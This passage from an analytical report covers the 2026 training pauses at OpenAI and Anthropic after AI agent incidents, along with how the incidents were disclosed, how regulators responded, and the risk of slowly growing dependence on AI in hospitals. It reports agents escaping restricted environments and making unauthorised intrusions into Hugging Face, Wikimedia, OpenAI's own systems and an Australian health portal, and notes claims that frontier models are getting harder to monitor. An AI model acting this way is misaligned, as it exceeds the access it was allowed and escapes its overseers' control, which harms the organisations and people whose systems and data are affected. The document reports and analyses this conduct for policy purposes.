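The first pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the cost of delayed research. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced the restart of the largest run once its new safety and security requirements were in place, and said it would release Astra soon.

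The second pause was shorter but broader, because it also stopped OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, but did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days later.

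Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. None of these announcements withdrew a product that customers already relied on. The pauses slowed the development of new models, and people kept using the existing ones.

### What outsiders could find out

Some organisations found traces of the agents on their own. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its systems and found that agents linked to OpenAI had made unauthorised test edits, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). Readers never saw the edits. But the foundation could search only its own systems, and only OpenAI had records of what its agents had done across all systems.

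Even OpenAI did not know the full extent of the incidents. It was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, which it said could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations. In October its public incident page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The four newest cases all dated from June, but OpenAI had discovered three of them only in August or September. One case can affect several organisations, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

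The Medicare case shows how this delay affected a government. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the June access to Australia's national health data portal. OpenAI had informed his government ten to fourteen weeks after the event. The portal's operators had the right to close it throughout that time, but that right was of little use while they didn't know about the access.

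Independent reviewers also depended on the developer. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs of late May and the response of 5 July fell outside that period. In October the two groups published a separate pilot review that found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

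### How regulators and legislators responded

Both companies briefed the European Commission on the incidents before they told the public, officials told Foo (2026) on 31 July. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. It first used them in late August, when it requested information from more than 30 AI companies on matters such as security and testing by outside experts.

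All the companies replied, but on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, how the companies had responded and which models were involved, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

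By then, more than fifteen weeks had passed since OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach, and the second pause had been over for five weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It could still open formal investigations.

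*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market, whereas the model that drove the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the breach, which gives the Commission a firmer basis for acting.

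The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, protective measures, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

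A task force created by President Trump and co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The order could shorten delays like the one in Australia, but it doesn't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed. Ferguson told Reuters that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own, while OpenAI describes dangerous actions that no human directed. Whichever account is right, the developer ran the systems and would be accountable for them.

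Legislators have mostly held discussions and proposed bills. Senator Hawley used a Senate hearing to argue for liability, and an article on Rep. Lieu's website describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. On 13 October, Soham Mehta, a think tank researcher, described the Hugging Face breach to a Congressional Internet Caucus panel, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. His account closely followed what OpenAI had already published.

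### Whether outside pressure produced the pauses

No regulator ordered any of these pauses, but the prospect of regulation may have influenced them. The developers had reason to expect new rules and investigations, and they may have acted early to limit them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed its first pause as AI companies faced increased scrutiny. Anthropic disclosed its incidents, which dated back to April, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. In September, four days before the second pause, OpenAI promised to be open about its agents' behaviour even when the level of risk was uncertain.

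The timing also suggests that the developers had their own reasons to act. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, which any company would want to stop. The second pause began on the day of the incident, before the public knew about it. OpenAI may have expected criticism, but nobody outside the company was yet asking it to stop.

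Public pressure therefore probably explains the disclosures better than it explains the first decisions to stop. It may also have made the pauses longer and the new safeguards stricter, though the developers' accounts are not enough to establish this. This pressure may increase. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that the Financial Times cited and Uuk summarised.

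If outside pressure did produce the pauses, public bodies can influence developers without giving an order. But OpenAI decided what it had to fix before restarting and judged whether it had done so. The White House accord, signed during the second pause, gives its outside auditors no power to prevent a restart. A regulator that wanted a say in restarts would need the power to require evidence before training resumed, and staff who could assess that evidence quickly.

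### Why slow dependence raises no alarm

In most of these cases, somebody eventually had a specific event to investigate. At Hugging Face, intruders were on the company's systems, and once OpenAI had searched its records, it was clear whose agents they were. The region of forty hospitals has no such event and no clearly identifiable owner, so public pressure would be harder to build there.

The consequences of stopping a system also depend on whether people rely on it. OpenAI could pause its models for 11 days because they were in training, so the pause mostly affected OpenAI. Suppose a hospital relies on software to read 400 scans a day because it has lost its last radiologist. If the developer switched the software off for 11 days, 4,400 scans would go unread unless another hospital could take them. The developer would still be able to switch it off, but doing so could harm more patients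 than leaving it on.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff have to pause after an alert unless they show that it is false. The same idea could work for slow dependence on AI. Adoption normally follows the opposite rule, and hospitals, for example, keep automating until somebody proves that it does harm.

A health ministry could reverse this by setting a threshold for trainee numbers in advance. If the region's 80 senior radiologists retire evenly over ten years and training takes five, the region needs at least 40 trainees at any time to replace them. The ministry could set the threshold at 60 to leave a margin. If the number fell below 60, hospitals could not extend automated reading until someone had shown that the fall was harmless. The ministry would have to start counting trainees, and it would have to write the rule while hospitals still had enough radiologists to manage a pause.
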